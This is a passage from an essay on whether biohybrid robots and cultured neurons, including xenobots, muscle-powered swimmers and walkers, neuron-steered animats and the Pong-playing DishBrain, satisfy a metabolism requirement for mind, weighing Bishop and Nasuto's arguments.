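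A xenobot's movement is a weaker candidate. *Mind the matter* describes a xenobot as foraging around its dish, but it doesn't eat the cells it gathers. A fair test would be to gradually worsen the water on one side of a dish and see whether xenobots leave that side more often than swimmers that can't sense the change. The same test would suit neurobots, because a more complex path helps a swimmer only if it leads somewhere better.

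Swimming probably does a xenobot more harm than good, since it uses energy that the body can't replace. An anthrobot has food around it, but the food is equally available everywhere in the liquid. For behaviour to affect survival, a swimmer would need to be able to eat and to live in a dish where only some places had food.

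## Robots moved by living muscle

A muscle-driven robot has a synthetic body, usually of soft rubber or gel, and living muscle that bends it. Most are a centimetre or two long and swim or crawl in a dish of warm nutrient liquid. Engineers like muscle because it is soft, runs on sugar and can heal. Only the motor is alive in these robots, unlike in a xenobot, which consists entirely of living tissue. They are therefore a good test of whether a machine gains a metabolism when one of its parts has one.

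### How muscle moves a soft body

Muscle cells that grow in random directions pull against one another, so engineers have to line them up. The engineers print a pattern of sticky protein on the surface where the cells will grow, or cut grooves into it, and the cells grow along the pattern or grooves.

A muscle cell contracts when the voltage across its membrane changes and calcium builds up inside. An electric pulse in the surrounding liquid can trigger this, and so can blue light if researchers first give the cells the gene for a channel that opens in response to it. *Synthetic biology as driver for the biologization of materials sciences* explains that the open channel changes the voltage, so calcium builds up and the cell contracts. Heart muscle cells also beat on their own.

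Muscle can pull but not push. In a human arm, the triceps straightens the elbow after the biceps bends it. Many of these robots have only one layer of muscle, so they rely on an elastic body that bends as the muscle shortens and springs back when the muscle relaxes. One early swimmer was just a rubbery film covered in rat heart cells. It bent and recoiled with each beat and reached 24 millimetres per minute, according to *Biohybrid Soft Robots Powered by Myocyte*.

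### The ray and the fish

Park (2016) built a swimming robot modelled on a stingray at about a tenth of the size. It is 16.3 millimetres long and weighs about 10 milligrams. Its rubber body has a thin gold skeleton and a single layer of around 200,000 rat heart cells. The cells pull the fins down and the gold springs them back up. This design swam 2.7 times as fast as one without the gold.

A real ray's nervous system makes its fin muscles contract in order from front to back. Park's team produced the same sequence without neurons by laying the muscle in a winding path. A flash of light at the front of a fin sets off the first cells, and each cell passes the signal to its neighbours through connecting channels, so a wave of contraction travels along the fin. Robots that swam this way averaged 1.85 millimetres per second, compared with 1.03 when an electric field made all the muscle contract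 at once. The test involved only three of these robots.

The team steered the robot by flashing light at its left and right fins at different rates. They guided it around obstacles for about 250 millimetres, at roughly 1.5 millimetres per second.

Park calls this "phototactic guidance". Phototaxis is the movement of an organism towards or away from light, and some algae do it because they live on light. For the robot, light is only a signal to contract. A researcher steers it with the flashes and could steer it away from sugar as easily as towards it.

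A robot with heart cells can move without a flash of light to trigger it. In 2022, Lee and colleagues described a biohybrid fish with opposing layers of human heart muscle grown from stem cells. When one layer contracts, it stretches the other, which makes that layer contract in turn. *Biohybrid robots* (Webster-Wood, Guix and colleagues, 2022) cites the fish mainly as a way to learn how hearts pump, since stretching plays a similar role there.

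The fish is the best example of a muscle-driven robot that does more than follow outside commands. It produces its own rhythm, partly through the movement of its body. But this mechanism doesn't make the rhythm depend on what the muscle needs. If the sugar were running out on one side of the dish, alternately stretching and contracting would not take the fish to the other side.

### Walkers

Robots with skeletal muscle, the kind that moves an animal's limbs, can also walk. *A miniature humanoid biorobot on the run* (Min, Kim and Bashir, 2024) describes a two-legged walker that Kinjo and colleagues built in Tokyo. A float at the top keeps it upright in liquid, weights serve as feet, and each leg has a strip of muscle attached to flexible rubber. An electric pulse makes the muscle lift the leg, and the foot lands further forward when the pulse ends.

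The researchers made the robot walk at 5.4 millimetres per minute by stimulating its legs alternately every five seconds, according to Scimex's *Small steps from a robot with muscles is a giant leap*. They turned it 90 degrees in 62 seconds by stimulating only the right leg while the left one acted as an anchor. They moved the electrodes by hand, so a person chose every step.

A much faster robot from ETH Zurich is probably the strongest result of 2026 so far. In *Co-optimized volumetric muscle design for large dynamic deformations in versatile biohybrid robots*, Balciunaite, Michelis and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm, as the xenobot designers had, to decide where a robot's muscle should go. The resulting design was a layer of muscle attached to a layer of passive material. The team then grew mouse muscle on strips of soft gel 15 millimetres long. The best strip jumped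 5.1 millimetres off the bottom of the dish with a single contraction.

Another strip walked at 6.2 millimetres per second, about 70 times as fast as the Tokyo walker. That is roughly 25 body lengths per minute, more than any earlier biohybrid robot in the team's comparison. It moved best without stimulation, because the muscle happened to twitch by itself at the most effective rate, about three times a second.

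The team also placed a pillar and a corner in the robot's way. It slowed down and took about ten seconds to get around, but it kept twitching at the same rate. When it missed the gap, it bounced off the pillar. Balciunaite and colleagues say the robot was able to "navigate around a corner", but are clear that nothing was actively controlling it. Blackiston's comparison of xenobots to windup toys seems to fit this robot at least as well.

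The best strips are also not typical. Of five the team tested, the weakest moved 0.5 millimetres per contraction and the strongest 6.6. *Bioprinting-Enabled Customization of Biohybrid Actuators* lists such biological variability among the field's major unsolved problems.

In an animal, skeletal muscle contracts when a motor neuron signals to it across a junction between the two cells. Some robots also have these junctions. Min and colleagues cite a swimmer that Aydin and colleagues reported in 2019 and a 2024 robot on a chip, meant for testing drugs against neurodegenerative disease. The neurons make these robots more like animals, but motor neurons mostly relay commands. In an animal, those commands come from the spinal cord and brain, which also receive signals about hunger and injury. A motor neuron in a dish has no source of commands unless someone provides one, so robots that use cultured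 neurons as controllers are a separate case.

### What keeps the muscle alive

Park's robot swam in a salt solution at 37 °C, fueled by glucose. The Tokyo walker's muscle loses its power when it dries out, according to Technology Networks, so the walker also has to stay in liquid. To work in air, a robot would need some kind of skin. Min and colleagues point out that this skin would have to limit evaporation and help keep the acidity of the fluid inside stable.

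Even in a good nutrient solution, engineered muscle can't be very thick. Oxygen and nutrients reach the cells by diffusion, the random drift of molecules, which is too slow beyond about 100 micrometres, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper. The ETH team's muscle layer was 300 micrometres thick, and in slices of it they found that the cells had accumulated in the top 100.

Animals avoid this limit because their blood vessels bring oxygen close to every cell, but cultured muscle usually has no blood vessels. The University of Tokyo's *Shuffling robot uses biological muscle to move and spin* (2024) mentions a nutrient supply as part of making thicker muscles for a robot that could walk on land. Balciunaite and colleagues avoided the problem by gluing two finished strips together, which increased the total movement without making the muscle thicker.

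Muscle also wears out. Heart muscle can contract millions of times without rest, while skeletal muscle tires but is easier to control and better at regenerating. Park's robot kept 80% of its initial speed for up to six days. Electrical stimulation can damage the tissue over time, because a current through the liquid can split water into harmful gases. Min and colleagues therefore suggest light as a safer trigger.

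### Does exercise count as self-maintenance?

Cultured muscle gets stronger with exercise. *Bio-hybrid soft robots with self-stimulating skeletons* describes a swimming robot whose skeleton is a spring. As the muscle matures, it twitches spontaneously and the spring pulls it back, and this exercise makes the finished muscle more forceful. The South China Morning Post reports that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences nearly doubled the strength of muscle by training it electrically and mechanically as it grew.

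A team in Singapore trained muscle without stimulating it. They linked two rings of muscle so that each continuously pulled against the other. They used one trained ring to move OstraBot, a swimming robot with two flexible tails. OstraBot swims three times as fast as versions with conventionally cultured muscle, according to the National University of Singapore (2026). AlphaGalileo's *What a flex* (2026) calls this the fastest swimming reported for a biohybrid robot.

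One could reasonably call this self-maintenance. The muscle's activity changes its structure, which changes what it can do next, and the cells make the extra protein themselves. Muscle also seems to need something to pull against to keep its shape. In the ETH team's early attempts, muscle that came off its gel shrank within 48 hours. Maintaining the muscle is therefore hard to separate from using it, and a follower of Maturana and Varela could fairly count exercise as part of how the tissue produces itself.

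But all this training takes place while the muscle is growing, so it may only help the tissue develop properly. The groups emphasise gains in force and speed, which don't show that trained muscle survives longer. A more informative experiment would train some muscles after they have matured, leave others idle, and compare how long they last in the same liquid.

Even if the trained muscles lasted longer, exercise would not count as adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense. The muscle responds to a load whether or not the load is related to a threat to its survival. A stronger OstraBot gets no extra food and probably uses more energy.

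### Muscle compared with batteries

Fat stores about 15 times as much energy per kilogram as the best lithium-ion batteries. Kuplinov (2025), in *The biohybrid autonomous robots (BAR)*, calculates how much of this advantage would remain in a large robot that ran on fat and moved with muscle. Nobody has built one. The formula is simple:

useful energy per kilogram = stored energy × efficiency × share of the robot's mass available for work and fuel

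A kilogram of fat holds 9,300 kilocalories. Muscle turns only about 20% of this into work, whereas an electric motor turns about 83% of its electricity into work. Kuplinov also sets aside 27% of the robot's mass for organs, blood, tubes and electronics. After both reductions, a kilogram of fat provides about 1,354 useful kilocalories.

The best batteries provide 507 useful kilocalories per kilogram, and fat provides about 2.7 times as much. The paper's headline figure of "up to 5.1 times" compares fat with mass-produced batteries, which hold roughly half as much as the best ones. Sugar provides at most twice as much as mass-produced batteries. These figures assume that the robot takes its oxygen from the air, because an oxygen cylinder would add too much mass.

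They also leave out basal metabolism, the energy that living tissue uses even at rest. Kuplinov assumes this takes 2,500 kilocalories a day, about what a person eats. A fat-powered robot would then need to do at least 230 kilocalories of useful work a day to beat the best batteries. It would burn 4,080 kilocalories to do this, with 61% going to basal metabolism and less than 6% to useful work. A sugar-powered robot would need to do 2,500 kilocalories of useful work and burn almost five kilograms of sugar, which Kuplinov doesn't consider competitive.

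A robot that works hard every day would therefore benefit most from muscle. One that mostly stands idle would be better off with a battery, since its owner can switch the robot off. Kuplinov suggests storing idle muscle robots at 3 to 5 °C to slow their metabolism.

By the same formula, a robot with a gas generator gets 2,698 useful kilocalories per kilogram of fuel and one with an ethanol fuel cell gets 2,712, both about twice as much as the fat-powered robot. The fuel-cell figure is too high because it leaves out the mass of the equipment. Kuplinov calls all these numbers preliminary estimates, and they seem too rough to settle which robot is best, but they show how much energy it takes to keep muscle alive.

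The design also shows what large muscles would need in place of a dish. Kuplinov's robot has a heart, lungs, liver and kidneys, or substitutes for them, which the paper counts as "ballast" because they do no useful work. A defender of the metabolism requirement would find them the most interesting part of the robot, because each organ would help keep the others alive. The heart would pump blood to the muscle, the lungs would add oxygen and the kidneys would clean the blood. Electronics would still control the muscles, and people would still have to supply the fat.

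### The five questions

The existing robots have none of these organs, and the answers for the muscle and for the whole robot are quite different.

| Question | The muscle | The whole robot |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes. It turns glucose into movement. | Only in its muscle. Any lamps or electrodes use electricity. |
| Self-production | Partly. Its cells maintain themselves, and it builds fibres and strengthens with use. | No. Nothing in it makes or repairs the rubber, gel or gold. |
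| Precariousness | Yes for each cell. The tissue also needs something to pull against. | No. If the muscle dies, the frame remains intact. |
| Adaptivity | It responds to load, but there is no evidence that it counters threats to its survival. | No evidence. The ETH walker kept the same rhythm when it met an obstacle. |
| Behaviour | Exercise may help preserve it, but moving brings it no food. | Hardly. A technician supplies the nutrients wherever it goes. |

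The muscle fits Boden's strongest definition of metabolism fairly well, but it maintains only itself. If Park's robot tore a fin, its heart cells could not make more rubber to repair it.

Adaptivity would require the muscle to respond to the robot's circumstances in ways that help the robot survive. A first step would be a closed loop, in which a system's output changes its next input. *Wireless bioelectronic control architectures for muscle-powered biohybrid robotic systems* treats closed-loop control mainly as a goal for future robots. The fish already has such a loop between its two layers of muscle, but it only keeps the muscle beating.

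It might not be very hard to make the muscle's survival depend on its movement. Engineers have already built small pumps driven by cultured muscle. If one of these pumped fresh nutrients to its own cells, and the cells would die without the pumping, contracting would help keep the muscle alive, much as a heart's beating helps supply the heart. Someone would still have to provide the nutrients, but the device would do better on precariousness and behaviour than any robot in this section.

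Robots that use muscle taken directly from an animal show most clearly how having living parts differs from being a living whole. *A swimming robot actuated by living muscle tissue* (Herr and Dennis, 2004) describes a swimmer built with two frog leg muscles. *Researchers Develop Wireless, Light-Controlled Biosyncretic Manta Ray Robot with High Mobility* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026) describes a robot that swims using bullfrog muscle and is controlled by near-infrared light.

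A frog's leg muscle burns fuel and contracts in much the same way in a robot as in the frog. But the frog's jumping helps it catch the food that fuels the muscle, while the robot's swimming doesn't replace the fuel the muscle uses. The muscle in the robot is still alive, but it is no longer part of something that keeps itself alive. Conversely, a living person can have a nonliving part, such as a pacemaker.

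For the same reason, giving an AI a muscle-driven body would do little to satisfy a biological naturalist. Seth's argument depends on how closely a brain's signalling is tied to the work its cells do to stay alive. In Herr and Dennis's robot, a microcontroller sends the muscles a fixed pattern of pulses and receives nothing back, so it would send the same pulses even if the muscles were dead.

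## Robots steered by cultured neurons

Because neurons can produce commands that muscle can only carry out, several laboratories have connected living neurons to a robot and let the neurons' activity steer it. Brains are the clearest example of living tissue with a mind, so these robots test the metabolism requirement more directly than muscle-driven ones do.

The neurons stay in a dish, and a computer connects them to the robot in a closed loop. A sensor on the robot measures, for example, the brightness of a light. The computer turns the measurement into electric pulses that stimulate the neurons, and the neurons respond with spikes, the brief electrical signals they use to communicate. A program called the decoder turns the spikes into a speed for each wheel. The robot then moves, which changes what its sensor measures next.

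People design the decoder, and a clever design can make almost any neural activity look purposeful. To judge what the neurons contribute, one has to know how much of the robot's behavior comes from the decoder.

### A lamprey's brainstem

The earliest of these robots used an intact piece of brain rather than cultured neurons. Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues removed the brains of larval sea lampreys, eel-like fish, and kept them in a salt solution at a constant temperature. They used a circuit that normally helps keep the fish upright, according to Discover's *smart food for robots*.

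Mussa-Ivaldi, Alford and colleagues (2010), in *New Perspectives on the Dialogue between Brains and Machines*, describe the loop connecting the robot and the brainstem. The robot had a light sensor on each side. Brighter light on one side increased the rate of pulses to an electrode on that side of the brainstem. Two more electrodes recorded from neurons that normally send the commands for swimming, and the activity on each side set the speed of the corresponding wheel.

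When the team shone a light, the robot usually moved towards it. Most of the excitatory pathways between the electrodes cross the brainstem, so a light on the right made the left wheel spin faster and turned the robot to the right. Sometimes pathways that stay on one side dominated, and the robot moved away. Science News' *Lamprey cyborg sees the light and responds* reports that the team tested more than 40 brains, and that the robot moved towards the light, moved away from it, circled or spiralled depending on where the electrodes were.

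The decoder did little except turn more spikes into a faster wheel, so most of the steering came from the tissue. That doesn't show that the brainstem was seeking light, because swapping the connections to the two wheels would have made the same spikes drive the robot away from the light.

The researchers also tried to predict the robot's path with simple formulas in place of the tissue. If *x* stands for the stimulation on the two sides and *y* for the recorded activity, the simplest formula is *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is a small table of numbers fitted to the data. Adding squares and cubes of *x* improved the predictions, but adding fourth powers made them much worse, because the formula began to fit noise. Another version worked better than any of these and had fewer numbers to fit:

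*y*(now) = *W* × *x*(now) + *V* × *y*(a moment ago)

The second table, *V*, describes how the neurons' activity depends on their own recent activity, so the tissue did more than pass signals along. But if a formula this short can approximate the tissue's behaviour, that behaviour is weak evidence of a mind.

Experience could also alter the tissue. The team reduced the left sensor's sensitivity to a tenth for about 20 minutes, exposed the robot to random lights, and then restored the sensor. Afterwards the robot kept veering to the right, probably because neurons on the right side of the brainstem, which had received less input than usual, had become less excitable. Reger, Sanguineti and colleagues (2000), in *Connecting Brains to Robots*, had already reported both short-term and long-term changes of this kind. But veering to the right did nothing to help the tissue survive. The longest anyone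 on the project had kept one of the brains alive was three days, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SCIENTISTS CREATE ROBO-FISH CYBORG*.

### Networks grown from loose rat neurons

*The Neurally Controlled Animat* (DeMarse, Wagenaar and colleagues, 2001) used rat neurons instead. The team separated cells from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and grew them on a multielectrode array, a chip with many small electrodes that stimulate neurons and record their activity. The neurons controlled an animat, a simulated animal in a virtual world. The word now also covers real robots steered by cultured neurons. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits DeMarse's team with the first closed-loop system in which cultured neurons had an external task.

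The decoder has to do more with signals from a culture than with signals from a brainstem. The lamprey's neurons already had a left and a right side, and some of them already sent commands for movement. Separating the rat neurons destroyed whatever wiring they had, and nothing in the new network linked a particular pattern of spikes to a particular direction, so the computer had to supply that link. In *The Neurally-controlled Artificial Animal*, DeMarse, Wagenaar and Potter (2002) connected the same kind of culture to a real robot, which used infrared sensors to measure its distance from eight emitters around a circular pen. The equipment determined whether the neurons' activity produced a step in a virtual world or a turn in a real one.

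DeMarse and colleagues presented the animat as a method for studying how living networks process information. The animat can serve this purpose well without being very capable.

A team at the University of Reading later built a similar robot. Slawomir Nasuto, a team member, and Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, describe it in *Of (zombie) mice and animats* (2013). The culture consists of tens of thousands of neurons from the cortex of foetal rats, growing on an 8-by-8 grid of electrodes. The neurons form a densely connected layer within a day and start to fire on their own within a week. Over the next few weeks this activity builds into bursts across the whole culture, which continue until the network matures at about a month.

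The robot, a commercial model with ultrasonic sensors, moved around a small pen. One computer used machine learning to pick out useful features of the neurons' activity, and another sent commands to the wheels. The robot could avoid obstacles, which Nasuto and Bishop call relatively simple behaviour.

It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the neurons. A machine-learning program that searches neural activity for useful features may find some even in a network that does nothing to avoid obstacles. One could check by running the same program on activity from a culture that received no sensor signals and counting how often the robot crashed. Nasuto and Bishop's account includes no such comparison.

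Solé and colleagues call such machines "hybrots" and hold that the machines' cognitive behaviour comes from the interaction between the living and engineered parts rather than from either alone. They would probably object to attributing some of the behaviour to each part separately. Their view is true of the loop as a whole, but the metabolism requirement concerns the living part, so it still matters what that part does.

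### Why living neurons might not bring meaning with them

Although Nasuto helped build the Reading robot, he and Bishop don't think machines like it understand anything. They start from Searle's argument that a man locked in a room could answer questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding a word. They imagine someone asking him, in Chinese, "Are you hungry?" The rules might produce a sensible reply, but it wouldn't depend on whether he was hungry. If nobody opened the door, he would starve without being able to ask for food.

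Nasuto and Bishop conclude that meaning must be tied to the internal state of a body as well as to the outside world. Adding more sensors to a robot doesn't help, because they give it only more symbols to process and more rules for processing them.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, extend this to the Reading robot. Their argument is roughly:

1. Something can have meaning for a system only if the system has a stake in its own continued existence.
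2. A system has such a stake only if it produces and maintains itself as a whole.
3. The Reading robot does not do this. Engineers put it together, and the neurons and the machine neither make nor repair each other.
4. Therefore nothing has meaning for the robot, even though its neurons are alive.

They call this kind of robot weakly embodied, meaning that someone outside the system made its parts and connected them to its controller. In a strongly embodied system, such as a rat, the materials, control processes and physical structure depend on one another's metabolism, and the system's own activity produces and sustains them. A wheeled robot controlled by neurons taken from a rat is still weakly embodied, even though its controller is alive.

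The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premise that engineers assembled the robot is hard to deny. The disputed premises are that meaning requires a stake and that a stake requires self-production. Enactivists accept something close to both, while computational functionalists have no reason to. The argument is therefore unlikely to change anyone's mind, but it does mean that people who already accept the metabolism requirement can't assume that adding neurons to a machine satisfies it.

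The argument also concerns meaning rather than experience. Bishop and Nasuto think that consciousness requires something to be at stake for the system. Without this claim, the argument would leave open whether a robot for which nothing has meaning is conscious.

### Is the Reading robot evidence for this?

Bishop and Nasuto also treat the robot as experimental support. They write that it showed no sign of independent agency or understanding, and they call the experiment a *reductio* of the idea that biological tissue is enough to produce a mind. In their view, the robot lacked "the right kind of whole-system metabolic organisation".

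This claim is too strong. The robot's task was to avoid obstacles in a pen, which gave it little opportunity to show understanding, so it is not surprising that it showed none. This result certainly doesn't mean that a culture of neurons could never be an agent. There are also several other explanations for why the robot did so little.

One explanation is that the culture was tiny compared with a rat's brain. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the worm *C. elegans* finds food and avoids danger with only 302 neurons.

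Differences in wiring and training may be a better explanation. The worm's neural connections evolved to control a worm, while the culture's connections looked more or less random. Later networks might do better with training. Nasuto and Bishop mention that Steve Potter's group taught an animat to move in a chosen direction by making its stimulation depend on its behaviour.

Neurons in an animal also receive hormones and other chemical signals from the body, but the neurons in the dish did not. Bishop and Nasuto mention this, but it is a different explanation from the lack of self-maintenance. If a technician added hormones to the liquid in a realistic pattern and the neurons then behaved much more like an agent, the missing chemical signals would explain the earlier shortfall, since the system would be no better at maintaining itself than before.

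The earlier paper gives some reason to take these alternatives seriously. The Reading cultures had working synapses for acetylcholine, a chemical involved in attention, learning and memory. Their connections also came to resemble the "small-world" networks of the cortex, in which any neuron can reach any other in a few steps. Nasuto and Bishop concluded that the cultures had the capacity for some of the information processing that intact brains do. Nobody had yet made full use of this capacity, so it would be odd to treat the same cultures as proof of what living tissue can't do.

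### The zombie mouse

Nasuto and Bishop can reply that their case doesn't depend on one small culture. They ask what would happen if the neurons were part of a full-sized brain in a complete, healthy body.

Nasuto and Bishop begin with real experiments on rats. John Chapin's group put electrodes into rats' brains, some in areas that process touch from the whiskers and one in an area involved in reward. After several days of training, the rats turned left or right on command and could be made to climb, but they refused to do anything they perceived as dangerous. Nasuto and Bishop think the training worked only because it used the rats' own desires, so the rats might have given the commands a meaning of their own.

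A different experiment avoided this problem. Karl Deisseroth's group gave neurons in a mouse's brain the gene for a light-sensitive protein, much as engineers do with muscle. The mouse kept turning left while the researchers shone light on its right motor cortex, and went back to exploring when they switched the light off.

The zombie mouse is a thought experiment that extends this. Suppose researchers controlled a mouse's brain so precisely that, whenever it saw a question in Chinese, it pressed levers that spelled out a correct answer. The mouse has a living brain and a body that maintains itself, but it wouldn't understand Chinese. An animal's needs normally cause its movements, but here the experimenters cause the movements, which then create needs by using up energy. Nasuto and Bishop argue that if a whole mouse can't acquire understanding this way, neither can an animat with a much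 poorer body. *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, which they wrote with two co-authors, develops the idea further.

This is a good reply to the objections about size and missing hormones, because the mouse has both the size and the hormones. But the mouse presumably still has a mind. It just doesn't understand the movements that someone else forces on it, much as a person doesn't decide to kick when a doctor taps their knee. The example shows only that forced behaviour can be meaningless to the animal performing it, not that the animal has no mind.

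It's also unclear whether the Reading robot's neurons were forced the way the mouse in Deisseroth's experiment was. The light in that experiment acted on the part of the brain that controls movement, so it more or less dictated what the mouse did. The robot's sensors stimulated the culture, whose own response then affected the wheels. This seems closer to touching a mouse's whiskers than to taking over its motor cortex. Nasuto and Bishop could answer that the engineers still chose what each pulse stood for, without regard to what the neurons needed.

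In the 2026 paper, the zombie mouse now behaves exactly like a normal mouse, finding food and avoiding predators, but has no inner life. This version is less useful because it assumes that the mouse lacks experience instead of giving a reason to think so. And if the mouse digests its food and heals its wounds, it maintains itself, so under Bishop and Nasuto's own theory it would seem to have a stake in its survival. They avoid this by describing it as a robot made of biological parts, with its behaviour organised from outside, but then it is no longer much like a mouse.

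### All or nothing?

Bishop and Nasuto have another reply to the suggestion that a bigger or better-trained culture might succeed. They draw on the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen, who thought that "closure to efficient causation" distinguishes organisms. This means that an organism itself produces whatever does the producing inside it. For example, an enzyme builds parts of the cell, and the cell builds the enzyme. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie argued mathematically that a system either has this closure or doesn't. If so, adding neurons to a dish will never bring the robot gradually closer to having it.

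Even if the mathematics is right about which systems are closed, the claim that a mind requires closure still depends on the philosophical premises above.

The emphasis on closure also makes single cells a problem. Bishop and Nasuto discuss *Stentor*, a single-celled organism without a nervous system that gradually stops contracting when prodded repeatedly. They consider this real learning, carried out by the chemistry of a cell that maintains itself. But a cultured neuron also maintains itself, and stimulation changes its chemistry too. If one cell's metabolism is enough to give *Stentor* a stake in what happens to it, it's hard to see why neurons would lose theirs when connected to a robot.

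The most plausible answer is that each neuron in the dish may have a stake, but only in its own survival. A neuron's need to keep its membrane intact gives it no stake in whether the robot hits a wall, so this answer leaves the conclusion about the robot unchanged.

Bishop and Nasuto write that "it would be dogmatic to exclude" artificial consciousness. They think a machine could be conscious if it really had the self-maintaining organisation, and they don't insist that it be biological. Seth also allows that a living machine might not be carbon-based.

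For neurons in a dish, the earlier paper borrows a more specific standard from Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson. They argued that a brain in a vat would count as having a body only if it had a substitute body that regulates its own internal state, interacts with the world and is under the brain's control. An incubator regulates the neurons' conditions, but the neurons don't control it. Kuplinov's proposed muscle robot, with its heart, lungs and kidneys, would come closer to meeting this standard if living neurons rather than electronics ran the organs.

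### The five questions

| Question | The neurons | The whole robot |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes. They live on nutrients in the liquid around them. | Only in the neurons. The wheels and computers use electricity. |
| Self-production | Partly. Each cell maintains itself, and cultured cells grow new connections. | No. Nothing in it makes or repairs the chip, the wheels or the computers. |
| Precariousness | Yes for each cell. | No. If the neurons die, the machine stays intact and can work with a new culture. |
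| Adaptivity | Stimulation changes their responses, but there is no evidence that the changes counter threats. | It avoids obstacles, but these don't threaten the neurons. |
| Behaviour | Steering brings them no food. | Hardly. Technicians look after the neurons wherever the robot goes. |

The Reading robot detected walls and turned away from them, which makes it look more adaptive than any muscle-driven robot. An animal turns away to avoid getting hurt, but a crash would not have damaged the robot's neurons, which were in a dish elsewhere.

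Engineers could change this by releasing nutrients into the dish only when the robot reached a charging station. Steering well would then help keep the neurons alive, so the robot would do much better on the question about behaviour. Bishop and Nasuto would probably remain unconvinced, because an engineer would have made the rule linking the charging station to the food. But a pet dog that learns to sit for a biscuit also depends on a rule someone else made, and the biscuit still matters to the dog. If the robot's case is different, it must be because the dog already had a body of its own to feed.

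## DishBrain: cultured neurons playing Pong

DishBrain is a system in which neurons in a dish play Pong, an early arcade game, by moving a paddle up and down to hit a ball. Like the animats, it uses a closed loop, but the neurons control a simulated paddle instead of a robot. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reported that the neurons' play improved within about five minutes.

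The team, led by the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, based the neurons' feedback on a theory that every self-organising system acts to avoid surprise, and did not reward good shots with food. If the theory is right, the neurons' play and an organism's efforts to stay alive have a common source, and DishBrain would come closer to meeting the metabolism requirement than the Reading robot did. Enactivists, however, think that avoiding surprise is different from staying alive.

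### How the game worked

The neurons came from the cortex of mouse embryos or from human stem cells. The team grew a thin layer of up to a million cells on a multielectrode array. The array had about 26,000 electrodes, and the equipment could read 1,024 of them at a time.

The computer used eight electrodes to signal where the ball was. It chose the electrode based on the ball's height relative to the paddle and set the pulse rate based on the ball's distance, from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle. Other electrodes recorded from two sets of "motor regions". Every ten milliseconds, the computer counted the spikes in each set and moved the paddle up if one set was more active and down if the other was. The team had assigned these regions arbitrarily, so the culture's firing had to change for the paddle to follow the ball.

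Every time the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the computer sent stronger pulses to random electrodes at random times for four seconds. Then, after a four-second pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

DishBrain's decoder processed the spikes less than the Reading robot's did. It used no machine learning to interpret them, but it did rescale each region's activity, because an unevenly active culture would otherwise drive the paddle to one side. The team chose the layout of the motor regions through a pilot study, in which an algorithm tried several layouts and favoured those that gave longer rallies. The team then used the layout it selected most often for every culture.

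The recording electrodes can also pick up the stimulating pulses and register them as spikes. The pulses that encode the ball's position could then move the paddle without any neural activity. The team suspected that this had raised the comparison chips' scores in an early pilot. Their first filter didn't work reliably, so they made the software ignore the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

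### How well the cultures played

Each session lasted 20 minutes. The researchers compared the first five minutes with the last fifteen, mainly by the average number of hits before a miss. They ran 101 sessions with 9 cultures of mouse neurons and 138 with 11 cultures of human neurons. For comparison, they ran 80 sessions on chips that held nutrient liquid but no cells, and 38 in which random noise moved the paddle. In another 42, cultures moved the paddle without receiving any signals about the ball.

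Rallies got significantly longer only in the mouse and human cultures that received the signals. In the last fifteen minutes, both had longer rallies than all the comparison groups. They also missed fewer balls on the first attempt than they had at the start. In a separate test, kidney cells, which don't fire like neurons, showed no improvement.

Kagan and colleagues report *t* = 10.44 for the human cultures' gain in rally length and *t* = 6.15 for the mouse cultures'. If these come from ordinary paired tests across sessions, the average human gain was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains across sessions, and the mouse figure was somewhat smaller. Statisticians would call these effects moderate to large. They show that the improvement was fairly consistent, but the cultures could still have played poorly.

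The cultures played Pong badly. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* that an average culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, missing the ball about every 17 seconds. The noise and pause after each miss took up eight of those seconds, so the ball was in play for only about nine seconds per rally. The original study counted anything over three hits as a long rally. Scientific American pointed out when that study appeared that DeepMind's algorithms had mastered Pong many years earlier.

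The size of the improvement also calls for caution. The human cultures started worse than the empty chips and the random noise, so part of their large gain came from making up for a poor start. In the last fifteen minutes, they had significantly more long rallies than the random noise but not than the empty chips. The statistical tests also appear to treat sessions as independent, although the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures. If some cultures are better than others, this would make the results look more certain than they are.

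The cultures did not reliably keep what they had learned. They seemed to start again in each new session, and Kagan and colleagues suggest this is because cortical cells don't specialise in long-term memory. The claim of learning within five minutes is therefore about a temporary change. One piece of evidence for that change is that the correlation between firing in the two sets of motor regions fell over the first five minutes and then levelled off. A lower correlation would help the paddle move in a definite direction, but time explained only about 1% of the variation in the correlation.

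A second experiment gives better evidence that the feedback mattered. Over 486 sessions, the team compared the normal game with two variations. In one, a miss led to silence instead of noise before the ball restarted in a random direction. In the other, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and kept going, so hits and misses had no consequences. Only cultures playing the normal game had significantly longer rallies as the session went on, though those that got silence still did better than those without feedback. Signals about the ball's position were therefore not enough for the cultures to improve.

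In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work "super cool" but unsurprising, since networks of neurons in the brain also adapt to their input. She described the results as simple circuit responses. Another objection, in a post on the sceptics' site The NESS (2022), is to the claim that the neurons played Pong, because a computer could have displayed the same inputs and outputs in hundreds of other ways. This is fair in that the neurons detected only a pattern of pulses, but it doesn't undermine the evidence that their firing changed in response to its consequences.

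### Free energy and surprise

A rat will learn a task for food, but there is no obvious way to reward neurons in a dish. The team got around this with the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the study's co-authors. According to the principle, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it had a model of the world and were trying to avoid inputs the model makes improbable.

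"Surprise" here means −ln *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability a model assigns to an input *s*, and it doesn't require anything to feel surprised. An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6.

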